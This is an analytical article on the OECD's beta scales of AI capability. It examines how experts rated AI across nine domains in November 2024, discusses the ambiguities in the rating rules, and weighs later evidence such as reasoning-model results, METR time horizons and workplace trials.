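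The language rating depends on which version applies. The experts placed LLMs at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 because LLMs hallucinated and couldn't do well-formed analytical reasoning or learn dynamically. The experts still gave them a 3, since they met most of the other requirements.

Of the three shortcomings, hallucination should count against level 3, because a level 3 system "reliably interprets and generates correct meanings". The shortcoming in learning shouldn't count, since level 3 requires only that developers can improve a system by fine-tuning. Whether reasoning counts depends on which table one reads. The full scale requires only "some forms" of problem solving, logic and social reasoning, which LLMs had in 2024, but the short version in the opening chapter describes "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". LLMs can be rated 3 on either table if a system needs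 to meet most aspects of the level, but hallucination alone keeps them at level 2 if it needs to meet all of them.

Metacognition was another borderline case. Hernández-Orallo and Chen put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", and the published rating is 2. The experts seem to have rounded up for language and down for metacognition, but the "most aspects" rule can explain both. LLMs struggled to integrate unfamiliar information and to evaluate their own knowledge, and these abilities make up a large part of level 3 in metacognition. The ratings suggest that the experts used the more lenient rule, despite the description in the methods chapter.

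The two versions are compatible if "most" is the requirement for a single system and "all" describes what the best systems can do between them. This reading fits the methods chapter, where the OECD adds that any specific system may lack some aspects because of its design, and that the scales reflect the general state of the art. It doesn't reconcile the two versions for language, though, because the alternatives to LLMs were weaker and did not make up for hallucination.

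One level is a big difference on a five-level scale. If a job requires level 3 in language, a rating of 2 instead of 3 means that AI falls short of the requirement. The rule also matters for the OECD's proposed AGI benchmark, because under the lenient rule a system could be rated 5 while lacking part of a human ability. The lenient rule is reasonable for the middle levels, since few systems are equally good on every dimension, but level 5 needs the strict one. Rating each dimension separately would avoid much of the difficulty, though it would produce six numbers for language alone.

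### A rating for a field

A rating describes the best systems in a field, so an ordinary product may be well below it. The OECD rates language at level 3 because of LLMs like the one behind ChatGPT, but puts Apple's Siri at the low end of level 2, with weaker knowledge, reasoning and language skills. Vision is at level 3 even though half of the 120 applications were at level 2. In creativity, a typical LLM is at level 2, one level below AlphaZero.

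Systems at the same level can also be very different. ChatGPT 4o and Sony's social robot AIBO are both at level 2 in social interaction. ChatGPT has a strong social memory, but no body or sense of identity. AIBO has a body, a basic identity and some social perception, but is worse at solving social problems.

An outstanding system doesn't always raise the rating for its field. The experts knew of a few vision systems with some level 4 capabilities, but decided that they weren't reliable enough. They were more generous to AlphaZero, which they placed at level 3 in creativity. It reliably finds surprising strategies, but level 3 also includes integrating ideas across domains, and it is hard to see how a program for board games does this. Here too, the rating seems to depend on a system having to meet only "most aspects" of a level.

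### The draft scale for consciousness

According to Bortolaso, the draft scale for consciousness has five levels, like the other nine. The OECD left this scale out of the beta release and doesn't explain why in the abstract of the technical report.

The OECD had specialists to draw on. Its technical report lists Ryota Kanai as an expert author, but he signed none of the nine published scales, so he probably worked on this one. He also co-wrote *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report on whether current or near-term AI systems could be conscious. Two of its other co-authors, Matthias Michel and Eric Schwitzgebel, were among the OECD's reviewers and advisers.

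The OECD probably left the scale out partly because its rating rule doesn't suit consciousness. Experts can rate manipulation by watching what robots do, but behaviour is poor evidence of whether a system has experiences. An LLM learns from what people have written about their feelings, so it can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Butlin and colleagues instead assess AI systems against neuroscientific theories of consciousness. The same system might qualify under one theory and fail under another. Such a mixed result would be hard to turn into a single level, let alone one that AI reaches by performing reliably.

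A consciousness scale would also have been of little use for comparing AI with the abilities people use at work, because employers don't require a particular level of consciousness. Its absence does matter for AGI, because a system could reach level 5 on all nine scales without anyone having assessed whether it was conscious. The published scales still come close to the subject in places. Level 5 in creativity, for example, requires a system to have intrinsic goals and full agency.

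## What do the nine scales describe, and where was AI placed?

The OECD's experts placed AI at level 3 in four domains and at level 2 in the other five. The table summarizes the OECD's description of AI's level in each domain.

| Domain | Rating, November 2024 | What AI can do at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Understands and produces meaning reliably in many languages; handles text, speech and images |
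| Social interaction | 2 | Remembers events and adapts slightly; detects emotion from tone and context; tells individuals apart |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solves professional problems stated in a field's usual technical terms; predicts how a situation may change |
| Creativity | 3 | Produces valuable work that departs clearly from its training data; combines ideas across domains |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitors its own understanding; makes informed guesses when familiar material has gaps |
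| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Generalises from huge datasets to new situations, but doesn't learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Copes with some variation in lighting and in the look of objects; performs several subtasks |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handles objects of various shapes in controlled, fairly tidy settings without time pressure |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carries out short, well-defined tasks in mostly static surroundings, with little human contact |

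The OECD accepts that the ratings cluster in the middle largely because the experts used the lower levels for what AI had already achieved and the upper levels for what remained. A 3 in vision and a 3 in language therefore don't represent equal progress. Each means that AI had got about halfway up the steps that one group of experts chose for its own domain.

The levels also reflect what is difficult for AI, which often differs from what is difficult for people. Winning a video game with an unexpected strategy is a level 3 task in creativity, while unloading a dishwasher is a level 4 task in manipulation. The OECD left later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, for the next edition.

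### Language

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro built the language scale on six dimensions. The first is the meaning a system can handle, from single words to style. The others are modality (whether it reads, writes, listens or speaks), the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and the capacity to learn.

A level 1 program matches keywords in one language and has no knowledge of the world. A level 2 system produces grammatical sentences, but it draws its knowledge from a single corpus (a collection of texts) and works only in languages with plenty of data. A typical task is parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A level 3 system handles meaning reliably, draws on several corpora, and can support a language with a modest amount of training text. Typical tasks are scoring essays and sorting texts into categories.

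At level 4, a system interprets what people say in context, handles every modality and can carry on a dialogue using knowledge from the whole web. It also works in some languages with little written material. At level 5, it also captures humour and tone, updates its knowledge of the world in real time and learns any new language from a small dataset.

Researchers have produced thousands of tests of AI's language performance, including question answering, translation and dialogue. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in 2024, was only at the lower edge of level 3 of the language scale, largely because it hallucinated and reasoned poorly. It also struggled with subtle differences in meaning, but it had wide knowledge of the world and worked across many languages.

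This profile is uneven. Level 4 includes both web-scale knowledge and dialogue, and a chatbot trained on much of the web probably meets the first criterion and arguably meets the second. Its reasoning was well behind its knowledge. A rating of 3 is a reasonable summary of such a system, but a poor guide for someone who needs only one of the six dimensions.

For reaching the upper levels, the OECD gives most weight to reasoning and truth. LLMs had trouble incorporating structured knowledge, such as a database or an explicit set of rules, which limited their ability to judge whether a statement was true or to draw inferences in a specialised field. Their architecture also did not let them keep learning without a major rebuild. The OECD also notes that the benchmarks have linguistic and cultural biases that leave some languages poorly represented. The evidence behind the rating is therefore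 probably strongest for English and a few other widely used languages.

### Social interaction

Social ability is unusually hard to measure because people tend to believe that a machine is responding to them socially even when it isn't. A user's impression that a chatbot is sympathetic is therefore weak evidence of its social ability. Brian Scassellati, Ana Paiva and their 12 co-authors divided social ability into seven dimensions. Three concern the setting: whether the system has a body, how much it remembers of earlier encounters, and whether it has a distinct identity. The other four are skills in communicating, dealing with emotions, perceiving other people and solving social problems.

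A level 1 system can detect that somebody is there and give a scripted response. A level 2 system recognises individuals, notices emotion in a voice and applies what happened last time to a recurring problem, but it struggles with groups. At level 3, a system reads body language and infers people's intentions well enough to settle who goes first at a road junction. Attracting a waiter's attention requires level 4, where a system can also tell that a student has lost interest or choose when to interrupt a conversation. At level 5, a system fits into any social setting, learns unfamiliar norms and can describe a scene from someone else's point of view.

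GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both reached level 2 with nearly opposite strengths. GPT-4o was better at remembering and solving social problems, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity. An AIBO running GPT-4o would combine many of these strengths but would probably still miss level 3, because neither system could reliably infer intentions.

The main gap the OECD names is that AI lacked theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. As a result, AI misread cues and interrupted at the wrong time. It also offered stock reassurances where a person would have adjusted to how upset someone was, and it did not pick up unwritten rules. The OECD also lists limited social memory, which made conversations disjointed, although it credits GPT-4o with strong social memory. Both statements can be true if GPT-4o's memory was strong for a machine but weak by human standards.

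The authors accept that social interaction is possible without a body, but they treat full human interaction as something that happens between embodied individuals over time. A chatbot is therefore rated lower for lacking a body, even though a body doesn't matter in an exchange of emails. For such work, level 2 probably understates what LLMs could do.

### Problem solving

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen also used dimensions, four in all. Two of them, the type of solution a problem needs and the number of alternatives to consider, explained much of the difficulty in the early decades of AI. Most of what is still hard concerns the other two, which are the complexity of expert knowledge and the work of turning a real situation into a model that one can solve. Tests for both people and machines tend to leave out this modelling work, because whoever writes an exam question has already done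 much of it.

A sledge on a hill, which is not the OECD's example, makes the levels concrete.

1. The problem comes fully specified, for instance as an equation of motion to solve.
2. The problem comes in the usual terms of physics, as a block sliding down a plane. The system has to combine calculation with qualitative reasoning about what could happen next, such as whether the block stops or tips over.
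3. The problem is a story about a child on a sledge, and the system has to build the physical model from everyday language. Questions about ethics or other people's intentions also belong here if someone describes the situation directly.
4. Nobody states the problem. The system has to notice that the sledge run ends at a road and find a way to deal with it.
5. The problem is tangled up with others and crosses several fields. A town wants to close the hill, and the system has to handle the law, the injury risk and a group of angry parents.

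The best systems on this scale were symbolic programs. A planner receives a formal description of the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. A satisfiability solver determines whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. A model checker examines the states that a computer chip or program can reach and looks for errors. The experts rated all three at level 2.

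The OECD rates these programs at level 2 because they are superhuman in narrow domains. This is a weak reason, since speed and accuracy aren't supposed to raise a level. The full description of level 1 also includes planning, scheduling and logical constraints, which seem to cover a planner quite well. A better argument for level 2 is that a planner has to predict how each action will change the situation, and the level 2 description includes predicting transitions between states.

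LLMs, by contrast, met level 3's requirement for everyday language, but hallucination made them too brittle for problems much above level 1. The experts reached the same conclusion about the preview version of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Social agents had the same strength and weakness.

One could try to combine the two by having an LLM translate a problem into a planner's formal language, but the planner's solution would be only as good as the translation. Forbus and Kyllonen consider translating a messy situation into a formal model the hardest part of problem solving. They acknowledge that AI had made progress in mathematics, but found it weaker in common sense, particularly about how physical objects move through space, and in adapting to unfamiliar situations.

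### Creativity

Researchers have defined human creativity in a hundred or more ways. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi started from two well-known accounts, by Margaret Boden and Mel Rhodes, when they developed their creativity scale. The first three levels are based on what a system produces, while the top two are based mostly on how and why it produces it.

On the creativity scale, output at level 1 only has to be valuable, meaning useful and typical of its kind. The OECD compares such systems to cover bands, and one of its examples is a recipe with a sensible substitute for one ingredient. Level 2 output must also be novel, such as a portrait of a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters. Level 3 adds surprise, the last of what the OECD considers the three basic requirements of creativity. At level 4, a system searches, revises and adapts its work to an occasion,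 much as ordinary people do. At level 5, it decides for itself what to create and when, and its work is as good as that of world-class artists and inventors.

AlphaZero, the system behind the rating of 3, combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible moves, which is why the OECD calls it neuro-symbolic. The OECD rates typical LLMs one level lower. It argues that their output is often useful and sometimes new, but can't differ substantially from existing human knowledge because they depend on text that people have written.

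This argument is based on how LLMs work, and there was no comprehensive test of AI's creativity to check it against. It explains the contrast with AlphaZero well enough, since a program that learns by playing against itself isn't limited to what human players have tried. But people also build new ideas out of old ones, and a combination can be surprising even when its parts are familiar. The OECD isn't entirely consistent on this point. In the full scales, it finds novelty and surprise in recent foundation models (the general-purpose models that include LLMs) and in image-generating diffusion models, but a few lines later it reports that most generative AI struggles to surprise. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 therefore depends on how often, and by how much, a system has to surprise the experts.

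The examples at level 4, which include a wedding speech, a letter to a newspaper after a sad event and a thoughtful diary entry, are more ordinary than those at level 3. An LLM could write all of these on request in 2024, but level 4 requires a system that picks the right moments from the couple's lives, notices that a joke won't work for this family and revises the speech. A reader who sees only the finished speech can't easily tell whether any of this happened, so level 4 will be hard to assess even when systems reach it.

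According to the authors, AI systems lacked intentions of their own and could not assess their own work or adapt when their surroundings changed, all of which the upper levels require. LLMs also seemed unable to produce work that advances human thought.

### Metacognition and critical thinking

According to José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, a task can demand metacognition in three ways. The system may have to monitor its progress and change its strategy, judge how likely it is to know something, or work out which information it has and which it still needs.

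The examples illustrate how much metacognition a task requires, not how hard the whole task is. At level 1, a robot has to cook vichyssoise, a cold leek and potato soup, for guests who can't tolerate lactose, and tell them how long it will take. This was far beyond the robots of 2024, but it requires little metacognition because the robot only has to check whether it can replace the cream and has the tools it needs. At level 5, an assistant has to find a file with a name like "eclipse" and email it to Jason. This is a minor office errand, but the assistant has to decide how similar a name is similar enough, when to conclude that the file doesn't exist, and whether it has access to the email system.

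The tasks between these two involve increasing uncertainty. At level 2, an assistant does a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, swaps unavailable products for similar ones and asks the customer only when in doubt. At level 4, it completes some paperwork and works out whether it has every attachment or needs to ask someone.

The OECD attributes the three tests behind the rating to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The best LLMs showed basic calibration on these tests. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about seven times out of ten when it is 70% sure.

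The experts' rating of 2 seems fair for LLMs that answer questions. It is less certain for agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, because all three tests consist of questions, while the examples from level 2 upwards mostly involve acting, as with the unfamiliar door handle at level 3. The OECD also put agents at level 2 and found that they had limited ability to monitor themselves and adjust.

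LLMs were less well calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, which tasks include from level 3 upwards, and were either overconfident or underconfident. The authors consider the benchmarks part of the problem, since existing tests often don't separate a task's difficulty from the amount of metacognition it requires.

### Knowledge, learning and memory

Christian Lebiere's scale follows the history of computing quite closely. Level 1 is the database, which stores facts in tables and rules and retrieves them exactly. Level 2 is the search engine, which uses statistical association to find relevant material in loosely organised text. Level 3 systems store what they have learned as distributed representations, which spread the meaning of a word over many numbers instead of keeping it in one labelled place. This lets them generalise to situations that were not in their data, and it is how LLMs work.

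A level 4 system would learn bit by bit from the world and from other agents, notice gaps in its knowledge and try to fill them. Tasks at this level take place in uncertain or changing surroundings, such as a household or a factory floor without fenced-off areas. A level 5 system would combine all kinds of knowledge, learning and memory as flexibly as a person does, so it could do scientific research or argue a legal case.

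Lebiere put AI at level 3 because LLMs learn from enormous datasets and then stop learning. A care worker learns on the first morning that a resident takes tea without milk, but an LLM that worked only from its training could not learn this until its developers trained it again. The rating stayed at level 3 even though researchers had built agents that gather their own knowledge in restricted domains and had made a few attempts at the general architectures of level 5.

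The OECD acknowledges that a system rated at one level may lack abilities from the levels below it. An LLM at level 3 may give the wrong figure for last year's sales, while a level 1 database would return the right one every time. A higher rating is therefore not a reason to prefer a system for keeping accounts, which is a level 1 task.

According to the OECD, AI systems had difficulty combining different kinds of knowledge, learning quickly, and transferring what they had learned to completely unfamiliar situations. People have declarative knowledge, such as dates, which they can put into words, and procedural knowledge, such as how to ride a bike. They also combine what they have just heard with general facts and memories of their own experiences.

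### Vision

Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead graded vision systems mainly by how much variety they can handle, both in what they look at and in the conditions. A production-line camera that is nearly perfect at spotting faulty parts may still be at level 1, because it does only one task and might fail if somebody moved the lamp. Most industrial vision applications are of this kind, as is software that reads postcodes.

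In driving, a level 2 system follows a lane and detects obstacles in a controlled setting. At level 3, the vision system of a high-end autonomous car combines information about the route, road and weather while tracking vehicles and pedestrians, but it would struggle outside its domain. A level 5 system copes with every variation in light, angle and surroundings that a human driver could, including unfamiliar ones. Face recognition appears at both levels 2 and 3, because identifying people at a fixed security gate is easier than doing so in changing conditions.

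At level 4, one system handles very different images, from microscope images to natural scenes, and performs many tasks that depend on each other. The report's example is a kitchen robot that has to recognise a shape, locate the object, find a place to grip it, track its movement and check the result.

According to the OECD, vision systems fell short of level 4 because they could not improve from their own feedback or cope with large changes in lighting and in the objects they were looking for.

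The authors also think that vision systems will have to keep learning after training to reach the top level. The experts found that the lack of continuous learning was also an obstacle in language and in knowledge, learning and memory. A reliable way for AI to learn while in use would probably help on three of the four scales where AI was already at level 3.

### Manipulation

The experts found much less progress in robots' handling of objects than in AI's work with text or images. Elena Messina's scale for this ability covers the movements a task requires, the object, the surroundings and constraints such as time or tight spaces. A robot's level depends on how widely it can generalise across all of these, and the scale includes typical tasks to show what each level adds.

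1. The robot takes boxes of cereal from positions it has been taught and puts them into cases. The objects are rigid, and a small change in the setting usually makes it fail.
2. It picks toy blocks off a table and puts them in a container. The blocks can lie anywhere within a certain area.
3. It sets a table for a meal. It has to select the right objects among others and handle shiny or slippery surfaces.
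4. It unloads a dishwasher, where objects hide one another and some have moving parts. It may still ask a person for confirmation, and it is slower than one.
5. It helps a person get dressed, or takes part in a search and rescue operation. It works as quickly and carefully as a skilled human and refuses tasks that are beyond it.

The typical state-of-the-art system, a robotic arm in a factory, did specific tasks well, including many kinds of picking and placing, but struggled with fragile or irregular objects and with objects whose position varied a lot. Messina therefore rated manipulation at level 2. A level 3 robot would handle objects of varying shape, size and weight amid moderate clutter and movement.

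The list helps explain why a robot that folds one kind of shirt in a demonstration hasn't reached level 4. Soft material that changes shape is difficult to fold, but the level depends on how many fabrics, tables and time limits the robot can handle. Few physical benchmarks measured this, and even fewer had public rankings that compared systems over time, so it was hard to tell how fast the field was progressing.

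Messina found that robots had particular trouble with tasks that needed both dexterity and reasoning. They were also poor at making decisions and learning during a movement, which people do whenever something slips.

### Robotic intelligence

The manipulation scale covers hand skills, and the robotic intelligence scale covers whether a machine can manage on its own in the world while carrying out a goal. Cherie Ho, Rebecca Martin, Jonathan Francis and Jean Oh describe robotic intelligence using six dimensions. Four concern the task: its complexity, how abstractly it is defined, how much social interaction it involves and what ethical issues it raises. The other two are the complexity of the surroundings and the amount of uncertainty.

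How abstract a task is makes a large difference. A robot told to "make the ward ready for the morning" must first work out what that involves, whereas moving a particular bin to a particular door needs no judgement. Level 2 robots get specific tasks with a clear measure of success, such as carrying medical supplies around a hospital or picking fruit. At level 3, a hospital robot handles both transport and cleaning, works with people and copes with several loosely defined subtasks. A level 4 robot can cook with whatever ingredients are available and understands its own limitations, although a person might find a better solution. At level 5, robots set creative goals for themselves and refuse tasks that are illegal or immoral.

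Level 1 covers robots that follow fixed instructions in a fully known environment, such as simple assembly machines. It also includes robotic vacuum cleaners, which is an odd choice because a living room is not a fully known environment.

Cars are another example of how the scales differ. Autonomous navigation is a typical level 3 task on the vision scale, but high-performance autonomous driving in varied and changing environments is at level 5 on the robotic intelligence scale. Besides good vision, driving requires predicting what a cyclist will do, interpreting a police officer's gesture and choosing between two bad options.

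The experts placed the best systems, including autonomous delivery robots and industrial automation, at level 2. These worked well in structured surroundings with predefined tasks. A delivery robot, for example, could navigate an area that had already been mapped. The OECD reports that robots could not reliably carry out multi-step tasks or collaborate with people, both of which level 3 requires. They also performed poorly when their information was incomplete or contradictory.

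Benchmarks for this scale were scarce. The field holds competitions in areas such as complex manufacturing, space exploration and services for people, but the rating mainly reflects a consensus among researchers. That consensus is useful because robotics researchers know how often their machines fail outside the laboratory. However, it is based on what they believed about their robots in 2024. Nobody had put a delivery robot and a factory system through the same tasks to see whether they belonged at the same level.

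## Do the November 2024 ratings still hold?

Most of the nine ratings probably still hold, but several now understate what the best AI systems can do, especially in reasoning and in long computer tasks. The OECD had not published new ratings by June 2026, but the old ones can be checked by comparing later evidence with the experts' reasons for not rating AI higher in 2024. The experts pointed to brittle reasoning, hallucination, poor self-monitoring, an inability to learn from experience, weak social understanding, and robots that could handle only orderly surroundings.

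*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) collects much of this evidence, up to October 2025. This OECD working paper, which does not represent the organisation's official views, describes four paths that AI could take by 2030 and scores each on the nine scales, starting from the November 2024 ratings. In the scenario where progress stalls after 2025, it keeps all nine ratings unchanged until 2030 and puts the change from 2025 at about zero.

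The paper carried the old ratings forward by a year without rating the systems of 2025, so this is not a finding that the ratings still held in 2025. It cites the OECD's own June 2025 report for its list of areas where people still outperform AI, such as continual learning, creativity and physical tasks. Treating that list as new evidence would count the experts' 2024 judgement twice. The test results it cites from other researchers are more useful.

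The OECD requires a system to perform "consistently and reliably" at a level but doesn't say how often it may fail. It therefore helps to separate the level the best systems reach dependably from the highest level they reach in a favourable domain, their peak. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the later evidence, not OECD ratings.

| Scale | OECD rating, November 2024 | Inferred dependable level | Inferred peak |
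|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3, more secure than before | 4 in widely used languages |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 is arguable in one-to-one text |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2, now probably for LLMs too | 3 on some well-specified work |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3, now with LLMs involved |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 in software |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | Parts of 4, through stored notes |
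| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4, as in 2024 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | Unclear |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | Above 2 in driving |

### Reasoning and hallucination

The experts found the preview of o1 too brittle for problems much above level 1. Developers have since trained such "reasoning" models far more heavily. They use reinforcement learning, giving a model problems with known answers, in mathematics for example, and rewarding reasoning that reaches the right answer. Some also reward correct intermediate steps. Developers now let the finished model use more computing power on each question, so that it can try an approach, check it and start again.

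Hobbs and colleagues report that in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for pre-university students, and at the world finals of a programming contest for university teams. On a set of PhD-level science questions, AI scored only slightly better than chance in 2023 but outperformed human experts by 2025.

Level 2 in problem solving covers professional problems stated in a field's usual technical terms, and many of these questions are of that kind. LLMs therefore probably reach the level that only symbolic software reached in 2024. The rating stays at 2, but the 3 for language and the 2 for problem solving used to come from different systems. If one LLM has both, the ratings are a better guide to what a single system can do.

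Level 3 is harder to judge because a system has to build its own model of a situation from an everyday description. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested AI on digital tasks that workers do in 44 occupations, from industrial engineering to nursing. Expert graders rated the leading AI system's work as good as or better than a human's in 47.6% of cases, which is close to parity. But the researchers had specified the tasks precisely, whereas a nurse on a ward has to work out what the task is before doing it. This removes much of the modelling work that the problem-solving scale describes as the hardest part.

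Researchers disagree about how far the gains extend to unfamiliar problems. Some think that LLMs mostly memorise examples and fill in the space between them, and that their vast knowledge conceals how weakly they reason. If so, a gold medal should hardly affect the rating, and progress could reach a limit. Others have found that models learn reusable concepts from particular examples, combine them flexibly, and form abstract concepts internally that they use in their predictions. Both sides may be partly right, since a model can form abstractions and still reason poorly about problems unlike those in its training data. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), among others, found such failures.

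The training method is another reason for caution, because it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and well-structured coding. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its gains seem to generalise less well than those from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. An olympiad medal is therefore weak evidence that a model could settle a dispute between neighbours, where a computer can't check the answer.

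The other problem is hallucination. In 2024 LLMs only just reached level 3 in language. Their reasoning has improved a great deal since, which makes the rating more secure. But in October 2025 Hobbs and colleagues still reported that hallucinations and a lack of robustness substantially reduced reliability, citing Song, Han and Goodman (2025). A falling rate of false statements would not show that models are now reliable enough, because the OECD hasn't set a maximum rate. A model that gets one fact in 50 wrong may be dependable enough for summarising emails but far too unreliable for working out drug doses.

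AI's uneven performance across languages is probably the clearest obstacle to level 4, which requires a system to work in some languages with little written material. Proietti, Perrelle and Navigli (2025) found that AI had matched humans on a test of translation quality for widely spoken languages. Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that its reasoning was substantially worse in languages with little data. The best LLMs may already look like level 4 to an English speaker, but the scale covers languages in general.

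In their scenario of slower progress, Hobbs and colleagues give language a 4 for 2030, even though the systems they describe still hallucinate occasionally. That rating fits the lenient "most aspects" rule, but under the strict rule the hallucinations could keep language below 4.

### Long tasks and self-monitoring

The rating of 2 for metacognition was based partly on agents' poor self-monitoring. The length of the tasks that agents can finish is indirect evidence of how well they monitor themselves, because an agent that doesn't notice its mistakes will rarely finish a long task. But agents can also finish longer tasks by making fewer mistakes.

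METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this length as a time horizon. Its researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. In its 2025 work on software tasks, METR found that the horizon had doubled every seven months.

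Hobbs and colleagues used horizons from several fields in their scenarios. In the scenario where progress stalls, they assumed that each horizon would double once more and then stop growing, so halving their figures for that scenario gives the approximate starting points in 2025. In the scenario where progress slows, they assumed that each doubling would take 30% longer.

| Kind of task | Implied horizon, 2025 | Mid-2030 if progress stalls | Mid-2030 if progress slows |
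|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | Half a day | 1 day | More than 1 month |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without human intervention | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Navigating websites | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Using a computer | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

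The stalled scenario's figure for software is already out of date. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, at least four times the level at which the scenario assumed progress would stop. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

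A long horizon at 50% success does not meet the OECD's demand for reliability. Someone who gives such an agent ten jobs at the edge of its horizon can expect about five to succeed, and may have to check all ten to find out which. Hobbs and colleagues also plot their software scenarios at 80% success, which is closer to what the OECD asks for. The horizon at 80% is shorter, because systems succeed more often on easier tasks. Even then, the agent fails about one job in five at the edge of its horizon, which few employers would call reliable.

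The kind of task matters as much as the success rate. In 2025 the horizon for software was about 60 times the horizon for navigating websites, although a person who can write a program can generally also book a train ticket online. The gap would probably be smaller if agents had a general ability to notice and correct their mistakes. Part of the gap is probably due to training, since software comes with tests that show whether it works.

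Workplace trials have had mixed results. Cui and colleagues (2025) found in randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company that developers with an AI coding assistant completed tasks at a 26% higher rate. Becker and colleagues (2025) found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower, even though the developers believed the tools had sped them up. These trials tested assistants that are now more than a year old, and they measured people's productivity, not the AI's own capability. But they show that good test results don't always lead to benefits at work.

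For metacognition, this evidence supports at most level 3 in software and a reliable level 2 elsewhere. Hobbs and colleagues describe something similar in a variant of their stalled scenario in which only metacognition rises to level 3. Agents in that variant do simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability, and more complex ones in fields with plenty of training data, such as software engineering. METR's 2026 result fits the software part of this description.

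Developers have also begun to use several agents that check each other's work. Such a group may catch errors that no member would notice in its own work. The beta scales have no settled way to rate these groups, and the OECD lists accounting for multi-agent systems among the refinements it still has to make. A group could earn a higher level if only the result counts, but not if metacognition has to take place within one system, though this difference would matter little to an employer.

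### Learning from experience, and creativity

The knowledge scale appears to have changed least. Hobbs and colleagues report that progress in AI memory still came mainly from larger context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) and from programs that save key information and retrieve it later.

Notes can partly make up for AI's inability to learn while in use. An AI assistant can record a care home resident's habits on Monday and look them up on Tuesday. Notes help less with skills, because a person who has lifted 50 patients has learned something that is hard to write down, and reading a description of it doesn't make the next person equally good. In late 2025, AI still largely lacked this kind of continual learning.

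Whether better notes could ever earn a 4 depends on whether the scale measures design or behaviour. Christian Lebiere based the 2024 rating on how systems are designed, and by that standard a fixed model that keeps notes hasn't learned anything. A rating based on behaviour would be more generous, because users can't always tell whether a system remembers something or has just looked it up. Hobbs and colleagues leave open whether researchers will find a way for models to keep learning or will gradually approximate it by improving note-based methods. For now, the evidence best supports a dependable 3.

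In creativity, newer systems weaken the OECD's argument that LLMs, unlike AlphaZero, can't depart substantially from what people have written. Evolutionary agents generate many candidate solutions, test them and vary the best to produce more, and some use LLMs to write the candidates. According to Hobbs and colleagues, AI systems have produced improved algorithms for data centres, chip design and AI training without human help.

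The OECD rated AlphaZero as a whole program, not just its neural network, so an LLM-based agent that finds a surprising and useful algorithm should also count as level 3, at least where a computer can test the result. This applies even though the LLM itself may still be doing level 2 work, with the agent reaching level 3 through testing and selection. Such agents add another kind of system at level 3 but don't raise the rating, because level 4 requires a system to judge its own work and adapt it to an occasion. An agent that relies on an external test does not have to do either.

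Hobbs and colleagues also mention AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, whose unconventional moves commentators called creative. Those moves were played in 2016, so they show what reinforcement learning can do but not that anything has changed since the rating.

### Social ability, vision and robots

Social interaction has the least new evidence. The 2024 rating rested partly on GPT-4o's lack of a body, which better conversation skills can't fix. Hobbs and colleagues wrote their stalled scenario to resemble the AI of 2025. In it, AI can analyse social situations in writing but can't contribute smoothly to a group conversation, and people have to adapt to it.

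In their scenario of slower progress, AI rates a 3 for social interaction in 2030. It converses more fluently one-to-one, keeps a more consistent persona and has a basic understanding of people's motives. Chatbots arguably do much of this in text already, which could justify a peak rating of 3. A dependable 3 would also require a system to read body language and infer people's intentions in shared physical spaces, and a chatbot's success in text is no evidence that it can.

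In vision, a few systems already showed some level 4 capabilities in 2024. Visual perception has improved since, and Hobbs and colleagues report that robots have become much better at interpreting their surroundings. AI has also become better at interpreting video and at operating a computer by looking at the screen. Screens are far more uniform than streets or kitchens, yet the horizon for computer use is very short, which suggests that good vision is not enough for these tasks. The failures may come from planning the clicks rather than from vision. None of this shows that a vision system can now cope with large changes in lighting and objects, or improve from its own feedback, so the rating should stay at 3.

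Better vision has not yet produced equally better hands. Hobbs and colleagues list several causes:

- There is too little good data for training robots.
- A robot's skills often fail in a new environment or on a new task.
- Robots reason poorly about cause and effect.
- They have trouble with long sequences of actions.

The robot arm's horizon was only about a minute and a half even in simulation, which leaves out much of what makes handling real objects difficult, such as a wet plate or a worn gripper. Robots have improved substantially in restricted settings, including prosthetics, assistive devices and specialised industrial systems, but a level on the manipulation scale depends on how widely a robot can generalise. In the scenario where progress slows, both physical scales stay at 2 until 2030. Both reach 3 only in a variant with new breakthroughs, in which simple robots carry out multi-step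 tasks despite changes in lighting, weather and clutter.

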